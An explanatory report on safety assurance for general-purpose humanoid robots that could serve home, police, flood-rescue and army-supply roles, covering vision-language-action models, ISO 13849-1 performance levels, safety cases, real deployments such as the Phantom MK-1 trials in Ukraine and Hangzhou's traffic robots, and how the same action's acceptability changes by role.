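# Safety assurance for robots that work in military, police, emergency and domestic roles

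## General-purpose robots and how machines are shown to be safe

A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of task in many places, usually on instruction in ordinary language. Most robots at work today either repeat a narrow sequence of movements that a programmer has fixed in advance or have a person steering them from a distance, as Parada (2026) observes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, makes the same few movements all day behind a fence, and safety engineers have long known how to keep people away from it. A general-purpose robot has no fence or fixed list of movements, and an army, a police force, a rescue service and a household might all want the same one. Safety assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a machine will not hurt people, and its established methods assume that the machine's job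 is known.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) define a generalist robot as one that takes a task instruction and sensor data, such as camera images and touch readings, and changes the world in response. The definition does not specify a body, so a pair of arms bolted to a table can qualify. Many developers build humanoids, robots with a roughly human form ("android" is the older word for one made to look human), because homes and workplaces already suit human reach and balance.

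### How a vision-language-action model drives a robot

Most of these machines run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, traces the development of these models from RT-2, a 2023 model that applied knowledge from pictures and text to robot control, to Nvidia's GR00T models for humanoids and π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence described in April 2026.

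π0.7 is a good place to see the workings. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, start from a network that has already learned to connect pictures with words, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed with what it did next. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to maximise, approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

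Here *a* stands for the next *H* movement commands, *o* for the recent camera images and joint positions, and *C* for the prompt. The network learns which movements are probable, given what the robot has just sensed and what someone has asked for. No term in the formula stands for harm, so the model learns caution only to the extent that the recordings and their labels contain it.

At run time, the model receives up to four camera views, the joint positions and the prompt, and returns a chunk of 50 future commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. Most of the team's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the robot acts on each set of images for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

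The prompt alone selects the task. One example in the paper begins "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler" and goes on to set a speed and a quality score. With a new prompt, the same network does a different job without retraining. Ai and colleagues tested the limits of this with a table-clearing task. The robots in the training data had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the new prompt asked for the reverse. π0.7 followed the reversed instruction far better than its predecessors did. This makes the robot more useful, but it is also a safety concern, because a prompt that overrides trained behaviour may override safe behaviour too.

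Longer jobs also need a planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, pairs a reasoning model, which breaks a request into steps and checks whether each has succeeded, with a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements. If a user wants a suitcase packed for London, the planner can look up the weather forecast and choose a rain jacket; the action model then turns "pack the rain jacket" into movements of a few seconds each. The same trained network, without adjustment, ran two different two-armed table-top robots and the upper body of a humanoid. By July 2026 whole humanoids were included. Parada describes one that walks to a table on a single instruction, picks up a watering can and places it in a bin on a low shelf. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, presents a planner that can hand movement over to any action model, so a finished robot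 may depend on two developers who have never tested their products together.

The competence of general-purpose robots is still uneven. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (the developer's summary sheet), reports best success rates of 75.6% on one robot body and 53.3% on another, both introduced in the model's final stage of training.

### Tasks, roles and a hypothetical city robot

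Peeling a carrot and carrying a box upstairs are tasks. A role is a job with its own purpose, authority, people and rules, such as home help or police patrol, and it contains many tasks. Some tasks, such as opening a door, belong to both of those roles. The robot's arm may move in exactly the same way whether a resident asked for the door to be opened or a police officer ordered it under laws that limit when the police may enter. π0.7's prompt has dedicated fields for the task, the speed and the quality of the work, but none for the authority behind the request, though a user could try to describe it in words. A role switch is the change of one robot from one role to another, whether by new equipment, new software or a command.

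The running example is a hypothetical 80 kg humanoid robot that belongs to a city. It helps in people's homes, supports police patrols, joins rescues during floods and, in wartime, carries supplies for the army. It is unarmed in every role, which simplifies the example, but showing that it is safe is still hard. A machine as heavy as an adult can crush a hand or knock over a child in any job. The people near it, the people who command it and the consequences if it stops all change from one job to the next.

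### Hazard, intended use and the light curtain

Engineers begin with hazards. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of its proposal for a new machinery law, define a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A swinging robot arm is one example. A hazard differs from a risk, which BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes as a combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.

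Nobody can estimate either without knowing what the machine is for, so the maker states an intended use and assesses the risks against it. A narrow statement does not limit the maker's responsibility to that use. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, as the EU's workplace safety agency EU-OSHA summarises it, machinery must meet the safety requirements in its intended use "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". Developers of robot models have still written narrow statements. The model card for the planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to property. Read strictly, those terms would exclude the planner from all four of the city robot's roles.

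Along with the intended use, the maker defines the operating domain, meaning the places, people, weather and other conditions in which it expects the robot to work. For a factory arm, this might be one cell with a dry floor and trained staff. Google DeepMind tested its on-device model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, so its model card does not cover the risks of moving platforms and whole-body control. The city robot's domain would have to include a cluttered kitchen, a street at night, moving water and a supply road in a war.

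A factory robot arm could strike a worker who reaches into its cell, so engineers put a light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, across the opening. When a hand breaks a beam, a controller detects the break and switches cut the power to the motors, while brakes hold the arm in place. Being still and unpowered is the arm's safe state, the condition a machine goes to when something is wrong. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, which here means the chain from beam to controller to switch.

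The international standard ISO 13849-1 governs chains like this. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what a designer must write down for each safety function. For the curtain, the triggering event is the broken beam, and the required reaction is to cut the power and apply the brakes. The designer must also specify the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the curtain must be active, what happens in a power cut and when the arm may restart. For example, if a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least a metre from the arm. The restart condition matters because an arm that restarted as soon as the beam cleared could hit someone who had walked right through the curtain.

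The last entry is the required performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliably the safety function works. The grade depends on dangerous failures, which BSI explains as failures that stop the function from operating when someone needs it, or make that more likely. A curtain that stops the arm when nobody is there costs the factory money but endangers no one, so that failure doesn't affect the grade. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a page from an equipment manual, gives the band for each grade, and the right-hand column converts the bands into years of non-stop running.

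| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers calculate these figures by adding the failure rates of the parts. If the curtain contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the switches 4 × 10⁻⁸, the total of 7 × 10⁻⁸ falls in band e, although the standard also sets conditions on how the parts are arranged and tested.

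This calculation works because engineers know how beams, relays and switches fail. They have no comparable figures for a large neural network, and DGUV notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. This gap matters because developers already use neural networks for similar jobs. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety components based on machine learning, and Parada reports that Google DeepMind's planner can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. A light curtain does the same job, but it only has to register a blocked beam, whereas the planner has to identify a person in an image. Parada supports her claim with benchmark results, but a benchmark score does not give a rate of dangerous failures per hour, and neither does a success rate of 75.6%, which measures completed tasks rather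 than injuries.

Google DeepMind recommends supplementing its models with separate controllers for balance, force and collision-free movement, and with functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. A safety layer is equipment of this general kind, made up of hardware and software that are separate from the robot's main controller and can limit or override the robot's actions. Building one for a humanoid is harder than putting a light curtain in front of a robot arm, partly because a walking robot falls over when its power is cut.

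Some harms could also occur even with a perfect stopping system. Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of dangerous physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what things mean. Their examples of semantic failures include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. In both cases, the robot may move slowly and touch no one. Engineers have good mathematics for physical safety, but Sinha and colleagues think it infeasible to write out every semantic rule in advance. They also doubt that the two kinds of safety can be cleanly separated, since a semantic mistake causes physical harm, often some time later.

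### Safety cases, assurance and certification

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. For the factory arm, the claim might be that it will not strike a worker in this cell. The argument is that anyone who reaches in must break a beam of the light curtain, and that breaking the beam stops the arm in time. The evidence consists of measured stopping times, failure calculations and tests of the installed curtain. If the arm is moved to a school workshop where people can reach it without breaking a beam, the argument fails, even though every component still works.

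Evidence of safety is harder to obtain for a general-purpose robot. Sinha and colleagues point out that real-world safety testing is unsafe, slow and costly. They expect developers to rely on written benchmarks, simulation and a limited number of hardware trials. The main difficulty, in their view, is making such tests trustworthy enough to support a safety claim. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that over 90% of the test runs during development took place in simulation. The team checked that the simulator ranked models in much the same order as tests on real robots did. This is enough to choose the better of two models, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often the chosen model fails, and a simulator can rank models correctly while giving a very inaccurate failure rate.

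Assurance is the justified confidence that such an argument gives. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets certain requirements. Either can exist without the other. A robot might have a certified emergency stop and still be unsafe in a kitchen, and a careful developer might have excellent evidence for a kind of machine that no body yet knows how to certify. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also relies on a declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer itself states that its product meets the legal requirements. If the product follows officially recognised standards, the law presumes that it meets the requirements those standards cover. The presumption goes no further, so it gives a buyer little reason to trust a neural network's choice of what to pick up next.

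### Four ways for one machine to change role

"One machine" for several roles can refer to quite different arrangements. These usually get harder to assure in the order below, though a refit that adds 30 kg may well need more testing than a one-line software fix.

A developer might license the same vision-language-action model to a household-robot maker and an army supplier, which each install it in their own machines. Each robot keeps one role, and each maker can write a safety case for one use and one operating domain. However, a weakness in the shared model would appear in both products, and the developer may know very little about where either of them operates.

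An owner might refit a robot for a new role, as when a city replaces its robot's hands with a winch before a flood. The same robot, with its existing wear and history, then has to be safe in both roles. The earlier test results no longer apply, because the winch changes the robot's weight, reach and stopping distance. The change is at least visible, and an inspector can weigh the winch and time the stop. Under the European Union's regulation, any person or firm that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must declare that the altered machine conforms. Non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

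A software update, unlike a new winch, adds nothing that an inspector can weigh. Engineers can usually say which properties a winch affects, but retraining a network may alter behaviour unrelated to the purpose of the update. Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question how far later training can improve safety on particular tasks without reducing general competence. Retraining can also be quick. Parada reports that Google DeepMind adapts its on-device model to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Repeating the safety tests could take much longer, but the city can keep the robot parked until they are done.

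A command to change roles during a shift removes that pause. If the city robot helps in a kitchen at two o'clock and joins a patrol at three, no technician intervenes between the two roles, and the robot must keep the abilities for both all day. Its safety case has to cover each role and the change between them, including an order that arrives while the robot is carrying a pan of hot soup upstairs. It also has to cover false orders, since Sinha and colleagues warn that intruders can send commands to robots that depend on remote computers. ISO 13849-1 already deals with a simpler version of the problem. DGUV explains that the standard treats mode selection as a safety function in its own right when the choice of operating mode turns safety functions on or off. By that rule, an order to change roles that altered the robot's protections would need a defined trigger, a permitted response time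 and a required performance level. A two-position key switch can meet such a specification, but it is much less clear how a spoken order could.

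## Where robots work now and whether one machine will do many jobs

The closest real counterpart to the hypothetical city robot is the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up. It is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 80 kg. According to VietNamNet's *Biến Ukraine thành 'thao trường' tỷ USD*, Foundation designed it for both industry and defence, and has tested it in factories and shipyards from Atlanta to Singapore, as well as in Ukraine. News coverage of such machines tends to mix daily use, short trials, procurement plans and company promises, which are very different kinds of evidence about how widely robots are used.

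### Armies

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026, but accounts differ on what they did there. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* describes tests of logistics in hazardous areas, backed by the US government and involving Ukrainian officials. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) reports that the two robots were limited to reconnaissance. The accounts probably differ because they draw on different founders. Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, spoke to the broadcaster CNBC about collecting supplies, while his co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former marine, spoke to the magazine *TIME* about scouting. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that Pathak also told Euronews the trial covered both, which is the most likely version. All these accounts rely on the company's founders,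 and none gives the number of runs or falls, or the share of the time that a person was steering.

The accounts agree more closely about the robot's faults. The MK-1 could carry only about 20 kg, had no waterproofing and drained its battery too quickly for sustained use. РБК-Украина's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* adds that it needed stronger joints and had to be able to get up by itself after a fall. About 20 motors drive the machine, and Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* points out that all of them have to work. The trial seems to have been useful to Foundation's engineers, but two robots with these limits are not a deployment that soldiers could depend on.

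Foundation's American contracts also look smaller than they first appeared. In April 2026 Semafor reported that the company had recently signed a $24 million deal with the Pentagon. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* summarises later reporting that Foundation inherited several of the contracts when it bought a Florida firm, Boardwalk Robotics, in late 2024, and got others through a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, and none is a bulk order for robots.

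On 18 November 2026 Foundation unveiled the successor, the Phantom MKII, which it had promised for April. The new robot weighs about 88 kg. Foundation says it can carry 90 kg held close to its body, work in rain and dust, and run for four to six hours on a charge. Antipov (2026), in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов*, notes that Foundation has shown recordings of lifting tests on a rig and of the robot in water and dust, but no independent test has confirmed that it can carry the full load in bad weather.

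Foundation has scaled back its production plans. In spring 2026 its targets were 10,000 robots that year and 50,000 by the end of 2027, up from 40 in 2025, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. By November, Antipov reports, the company expected to start production in early 2027 with several hundred machines and reach several thousand by the end of that year. Even this depends on money it may not have. It last paid its staff on 15 October and had announced no completed investment by 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Robotics Startup Loses Employee Health Benefits Amid Payroll Crisis*. Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, confirmed to Reuters that it was considering an investment. The amount was $150 million, according to company emails. In an email quoted in The Korea Times' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline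 for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), Pathak told employees that the trouble was a matter of timing and did not threaten the company's existence. A buyer would still want to know who would supply spare joints and software fixes if the company closed.

The best public evidence on China is a Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and company documents, which The Indian Express published in September 2026. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued a tender in May 2025 for one humanoid, including installation and training. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main research university, was for a system to help a humanoid perceive and handle objects. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids. Norinco,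 a state-owned arms maker, said in August that its full-size humanoid, Fuxi, can perform sentry duty, patrol and reconnaissance. It also offers a system for steering Fuxi remotely.

Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the tenders, or with which robots, and it found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit. The records show interest and some spending, on a still modest scale. The $300,000 for data equipment would buy one Phantom at the US government price Pathak gave in July for CNA's *Eric Trump-backed Foundation partners with AMD to develop humanoid robots*. The US Army is at a similar stage. In 2025 it opened a competition for military humanoids, with up to ten finalists due to run tests in 2026 and at most $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

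Armies already use other kinds of ground robot in large numbers. Ukraine's forces used them in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026 alone, according to figures from the government's Brave1 defence-technology programme cited by eWeek. Most of these robots were delivering ammunition, food and other supplies, the same work the Phantom was being tested for. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make them.

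### Police forces

Hangzhou, in eastern China, has gone furthest in putting humanoid robots to daily police use. The city's traffic police put 15 of them on duty around the West Lake scenic area on 1 May 2026, in time for the holiday crowds. Popa (2026), in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, reports that the robots make traffic gestures synchronised with the signals, warn pedestrians and cyclists who are about to break a rule, and give tourists directions. They work eight to nine hours a day alongside human officers.

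The Chinese traffic robots can't issue fines or detain anyone. A robot that detects a violation records it and sends the file to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. Popa explains that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment, so this arrangement keeps the robots within the law and avoids the question of what happens after a mistaken identification. But even without legal powers, a robot could wave a car into crossing traffic if its gestures fell out of step with the lights.

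The evidence is weaker for the robot police station in Bantian, a part of Shenzhen. In September 2026 NDTV Profit described a fleet of humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol vehicles that can patrol, look for missing people and respond to emergency alerts. Much of the report relies on social-media posts, including one from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, and it lists the robots' capabilities rather than work they have done. The mix of robots is still informative, because even a police force keen to show off humanoids bought several other kinds as well.

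Other uses are still being planned or discussed. Foundation has given US Department of Homeland Security officials at least one presentation about patrolling the Mexican border, according to a Fox News report cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, but any contract is some way off. CNN Indonesia's *Singapura bakal punya polisi robot humanoid AI 2028 nanti* (2026) reports that Singapore has a target of 2028 for humanoids that help the police with dangerous tasks and also work in prisons. One government technology agency equips Singapore's police, prisons and fire service, and it would have an obvious motive to share a machine among them.

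Some police officers want humanoids for more routine work. *Humanoids in uniform*, written by Lieutenant Ravinder Singh for an American police audience, proposes using them to take minor reports, translate at the front desk and direct traffic after a crash, because many departments can't fill their vacancies. Singh would limit them to non-critical incidents and pair them with officers at first. He cites research that the public accepts robots more readily in support roles than in enforcement. His proposal looks much like what Hangzhou has done.

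### Rescue services and homes

Humanoids had their first big public test in rescue work. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a contest for robots that could work in a damaged plant built for people. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately degraded. Three teams completed all eight tasks.

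The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes. It could walk, but it knelt and rolled on wheels wherever the floor allowed. CHIMP, the Carnegie Mellon University robot that came third, had tracks on its limbs. Many of the robots that relied on two legs fell over, though one of them came second. Its team was from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which later became Foundation's research partner. The contest gave some support to both sides of the argument about humanoids. A roughly human shape with hands could do a string of unrelated jobs in a space made for people, but the designs that did best often avoided walking.

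Fire brigades still use simpler machines. When Notre-Dame burned in April 2019, Paris firefighters sent in Colossus, a remote-controlled tracked robot with a water cannon. eWeek reports that ground robots in Ukraine carry wounded soldiers out of combat zones, so a large share of today's robotic rescue work may be military. Humanoids appear in emergency work mostly in plans and sales pitches. The US Army's competition lists hazardous materials among the robots' possible uses, and the Chinese maker EngineAI (2026) offers its robots to developers who want to build products for industrial, home and hazardous work.

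In homes, specialised machines such as robot vacuum cleaners have been common for years, but humanoids are only starting to arrive. The Next Web reports that 1X is shipping a humanoid for household chores at $20,000. We can't tell from the price how many households have one, and it is also unclear what share of the chores the robot does unaided. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the robot then, watched a person in a virtual-reality headset steer it. The software has had a year to improve since, but measuring the improvement would require figures from the company on hours worked with and without an operator.

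Remote operation is also common outside the home. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, has a human operator control its factory robot AIR at the start of every job. It records the work and trains the robot on the recordings until the robot can do the task alone, typically within a month. The operator then remains available to handle anything unfamiliar. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but it makes reports of "deployed" robots hard to interpret, since a person may be making the decisions that the buyer attributes to the machine.

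Other makers haven't reached customers yet. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng trained its new humanoid, Iron, in a factory that covered 15 jobs and 250 scenarios. Xpeng had not sold one as of November 2026, according to BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy*. The company plans mass production for early 2027 and will first use the robots to help sell cars in its showrooms.

### Why one machine might take many jobs

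A robot of roughly human shape can use stairs, ladders, door handles and vehicles without modification. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in The Next Web's article on the Ukraine trial that the stairwells, basements and narrow corridors of urban fighting suit human movement. The same is true of a burning block of flats or an old person's kitchen. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that a robot with two hands and two feet could in theory combine mobility, climbing and manipulation. A drone can reach a fourth-floor window and a tracked robot can push through rubble, but neither could easily climb the stairs, open the door and carry out a box of medicine.

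Price is another reason one machine might do many jobs. A household market could support production on a scale that no army or fire brigade could justify alone, and all of them would benefit from the lower cost. Goldman Sachs projected shipments of 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, according to The Next Web. bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, citing *TIME*, reports Foundation's claim that it could bring the price of a Phantom below $20,000 if it built 500,000 of them. That figure is hopeful, since the company had made 40 robots in 2025. Still, 1X's household price is one-fifteenth of what Foundation charges the US government, and any public buyer would be tempted to adapt the cheaper machine, even if the two differ greatly in strength and toughness.

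A general-purpose robot could also learn from every job its copies do. Embodied AI states that each of its robots can use what earlier ones learned. Antipov reports Pathak's claim that the software for the new Phantom can learn some tasks from 60 demonstrations. EngineAI trained its vision-language-action model on 50,000 hours of human movement and reports a 90% success rate on unseen combinations of instructions. If figures like these hold up outside the companies' own tests, teaching a robot a new job would cost much less than designing a new machine for that job, and a firm with robots in many kinds of workplace would have the most varied training data.

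Finally, the same companies already sell to very different customers. Foundation leases the Phantom to industry for about $100,000 a year and sells it to the US government for materials handling and reconnaissance. It also claims that its robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025, but it's unclear from that figure what the robots did, and eWeek reports that the MK-1 was unveiled in October of that year. Technology moves between civilian and military markets in both directions. Reuters found that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, had based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military had paid for. BofA Global Research credits Chinese firms with about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and Reuters concludes that the PLA can draw on an expanding civilian industry. That gives the PLA a reason to adapt household and factory robots before it commissions its own.

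### Why most jobs might go to specialised machines

Critics of humanoid robots mostly start with cost. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CNBC that making robots look like humans is a complex and expensive engineering problem, and that Ukraine has shown the value of building quickly and cheaply. A Phantom MK-1 costs about $150,000, a high price for a machine an army expects to lose. Chou, despite her interest in hands and feet, thinks four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and supply missions and easier to field in numbers. So far, the market favors these simpler machines. The Next Web reports that ARX Robotics, which makes military ground robots, is raising production to 1,800 a year at a new British plant, while Foundation initially plans several hundred humanoids.

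Batteries especially limit walking robots, because these robots use energy to stay upright as well as to do the job. The new Phantom carries 3 kWh, so a running time of four to six hours implies an average draw of 500 to 750 watts. Antipov notes that it will run down sooner under a full load. That running time may be enough for helping someone in a kitchen, but in a two-day flood the city robot would need repeated charging when the power might well be out. A tracked vehicle has far more room for batteries and does not have to balance when it stops.

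David Brandt, the chief technology officer of Universal Robots, makes the argument from reliability in Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation*. He compares a humanoid that has about 200 joints with an industrial arm that has six, and argues that even very reliable parts can't save the humanoid from a lower overall reliability. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that each joint gets through a shift without failing with probability *r*, that joints fail independently, and that one failed joint stops the robot. The chance that a robot with *n* joints finishes the shift is then

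$$R = r^n$$

With *r* at 99.99%, the results are as follows.

| Joints | Comparable machine | Chance of finishing the shift | Roughly one failed shift in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Industrial arm | 99.94% | 1,670 |
| 20 | Phantom MK-1, by its motor count | 99.80% | 500 |
| 76 | Xpeng's Iron | 99.24% | 130 |
| 200 | Brandt's humanoid | 98.02% | 50 |

The value of *r* is only an illustration, but the ratios between the rows hold for any reliable joint. Brandt's comparison overstates the gap for current machines, because his figure of 200 is well above what the Phantom or even the Iron has. His employer also sells six-joint arms. Some of a humanoid's joints also matter less than others, since a robot with a stiff finger may still finish its patrol. Even so, on these assumptions the Iron would break down about 13 times as often as the arm, and a failed ankle can make it fall.

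Brandt applies the risk assessment behind ISO 13849-1 to falls by a robot of more than 30 kg. He concludes that the function that keeps it upright needs at least performance level c in a controlled workplace, and level e where children or stairs are present. Few makers could meet these requirements. A robot on a wide wheeled base largely avoids the problem. Embodied AI calls its AIR robot a humanoid but gave it wheels, because they are steadier and factory floors are flat.

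Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace human forces before humanoids do. Foundation's position is closer to his than its publicity suggests. According to DonanımHaber, Pathak doesn't expect humanoids to replace drones, but sees a new kind of work for them between what drones do and what soldiers do.

### How the two forecasts fit together

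The dispute is smaller than it looks because "general" can describe a model, a design or an individual robot. The argument from shared data mainly supports general models. Google DeepMind's network already runs on several robot bodies, and EngineAI claims that its movement model adapts to different robots. If one model can control many bodies, a city can benefit from shared learning and still use a wheeled robot for deliveries. Cheap mass production favours a common design, but it doesn't require each robot to do more than one job. Vans of the same model, for example, can be used as ambulances or for bakery deliveries without any one van doing both.

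The case for sharing one robot between roles is weaker, and it hardly appears in the sources that promote humanoids. The roles in the city robot's list tend to come up at the same time. In a flood, the rescue service, the police and people stuck in their homes would all want the robot on the same night. Sharing would save money by using idle hours, such as noon for a robot that helps with breakfast, but it would leave the city with too few robots on the worst days. It makes more sense for a small town, a ship or a remote base, where a second robot might stand unused for months and there may be no room for it.

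Specialised machines will probably keep most of the outdoor and high-volume work for some years, while humanoids will probably be tried in jobs that require both using hands and climbing stairs. How many of those jobs humanoids take on will depend mostly on their price and reliability, and the published figures for both come largely from companies that sell robots. Predictions for military use vary accordingly. Malcolm Davis, an Australian defence analyst, told Reuters that humanoids are not practical on the battlefield now but could very well be in five to ten years. Wang Yonghua, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, says their wide use depends on technical breakthroughs, lower costs and industrial-scale production. Foundation's Pathak was aiming for front-line use with American forces within 12 to 18 months of spring 2026, but his company's difficulties since then make that timetable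 hard to believe.

### Role changes seen so far

Of the four ways for one machine to change role, only shared technology across separate robots already exists commercially. Foundation puts separate units of the same Phantom design into factories and a war zone. The reports do not show whether those units run identical software, and they involve one company rather than a model developer with several customers.

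Robots have also been refitted for new roles. In the most notorious case, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive in 2016. Ukraine's ground robots show how routine refits could become. eWeek says they deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded and, when fitted with remote-controlled weapons, take part in combat. The figures for these operations cover many models, so they don't show how often a particular vehicle has carried both ammunition and casualties. Some probably have, since a flat cargo deck needs little modification to take a stretcher.

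The evidence that software alone can change what a robot does is limited to new tasks within the same role. AIR learns a new job on the factory line, and the new Phantom is supposed to learn one from 60 demonstrations, but in both cases the robot stays with the same kind of owner and under the same rules. No account of the machines described here reports a software update moving a robot from a factory to a police force, or from a home to an army.

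No account shows a robot changing roles on command during a shift. The Hangzhou robots come closest because they alternate between directing traffic, warning cyclists and helping tourists, but these are all tasks within one police role, and an officer keeps the authority throughout. Bantian could be the first case. Its fleet patrols the streets and, according to NDTV Profit, also helps find missing people and responds to emergencies. The published description covers only the fleet as a whole, so it is unclear whether the same humanoid does both kinds of work. If it does, it moves between police work and rescue work in a single day.

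## How the same action can be safe in one role and dangerous in another

A robot may use the same movement to open a door in a home as on a police patrol. Whether the action is acceptable depends partly on things a camera cannot show, such as who sent the robot and what the person in front of it has agreed to. The table below compares six actions across the four roles of the hypothetical city robot. Local law could change some of the entries.

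| Action | Home help | Police patrol | Flood rescue | Army supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and stand still | Usually acceptable, since the resident can walk round it. Dangerous while it is supporting someone on the stairs. | Usually acceptable, since an officer can take over. Dangerous in a traffic lane. | Often unacceptable. A person it is carrying may drown, and it may block the only stairs. | Often unacceptable. It may block the road and leave soldiers short of supplies. |
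| Force a door | Only if the resident asks, or is in danger behind it. | Only when an officer with the legal power to enter orders it. | Acceptable if someone may be stuck inside. | Only on a commander's order. Civilians may live there, and the door may hide a booby trap. |
| Hold a person's arm | Acceptable to steady someone who wants help, but not to keep them in. | Unacceptable as a restraint, because arrests are a job for officers. | Acceptable, even if a frightened person pulls away, when letting go could kill them. | Acceptable to help a wounded soldier. Capturing people is no part of a supply job. |
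| Follow a stranger | Unacceptable. A household has no business tailing people. | Only when an officer has legal grounds and orders it. | Acceptable if the stranger is leading it to casualties. | Unacceptable without orders, since the stranger may lead it into an ambush. |
| Record video | Only what the task needs and the household has agreed to. | Acceptable in public places, with limits on who sees the footage and how long the police keep it. | Acceptable for finding people, but the footage should stay with the rescue service. | Acceptable for steering, but transmitting it may reveal where the soldiers are. |
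| Obey whoever is speaking | Acceptable for residents, within limits, but not for a caller at the door. | Unacceptable. Only the assigned officers give orders. | Unacceptable for orders, though anyone may have useful information. | Unacceptable. The speaker may be an enemy. |

### What changes with the role

*The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on a meeting of 22 experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares the rules on force for soldiers and police. In combat, the law presumes that attacking an enemy fighter is necessary. Police must capture a suspect rather than kill him unless he poses an imminent threat to life, and even then they may use lethal force only as a last resort. Proportionality in combat counts only harm to civilians and their property, while in policing it also counts harm to the suspect. Police must plan to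 avoid using force at all, whereas soldiers must take care to spare civilians.

Police still have duties after they use force. UN principles, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, require medical aid for anyone injured at the earliest possible moment, and a public emergency does not justify departing from them. A patrol robot that froze in a doorway could keep an ambulance crew from reaching an injured suspect.

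In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets a carer restrain someone who cannot make the relevant decision, but only to prevent harm to that person and only in proportion to the harm. The city robot carries no weapon, but an 80 kg machine uses force when it grips someone's wrist. The grip that steadies a man as he gets out of the bath would be unlawful restraint if it stopped him from going for a walk when he was able to make that decision.

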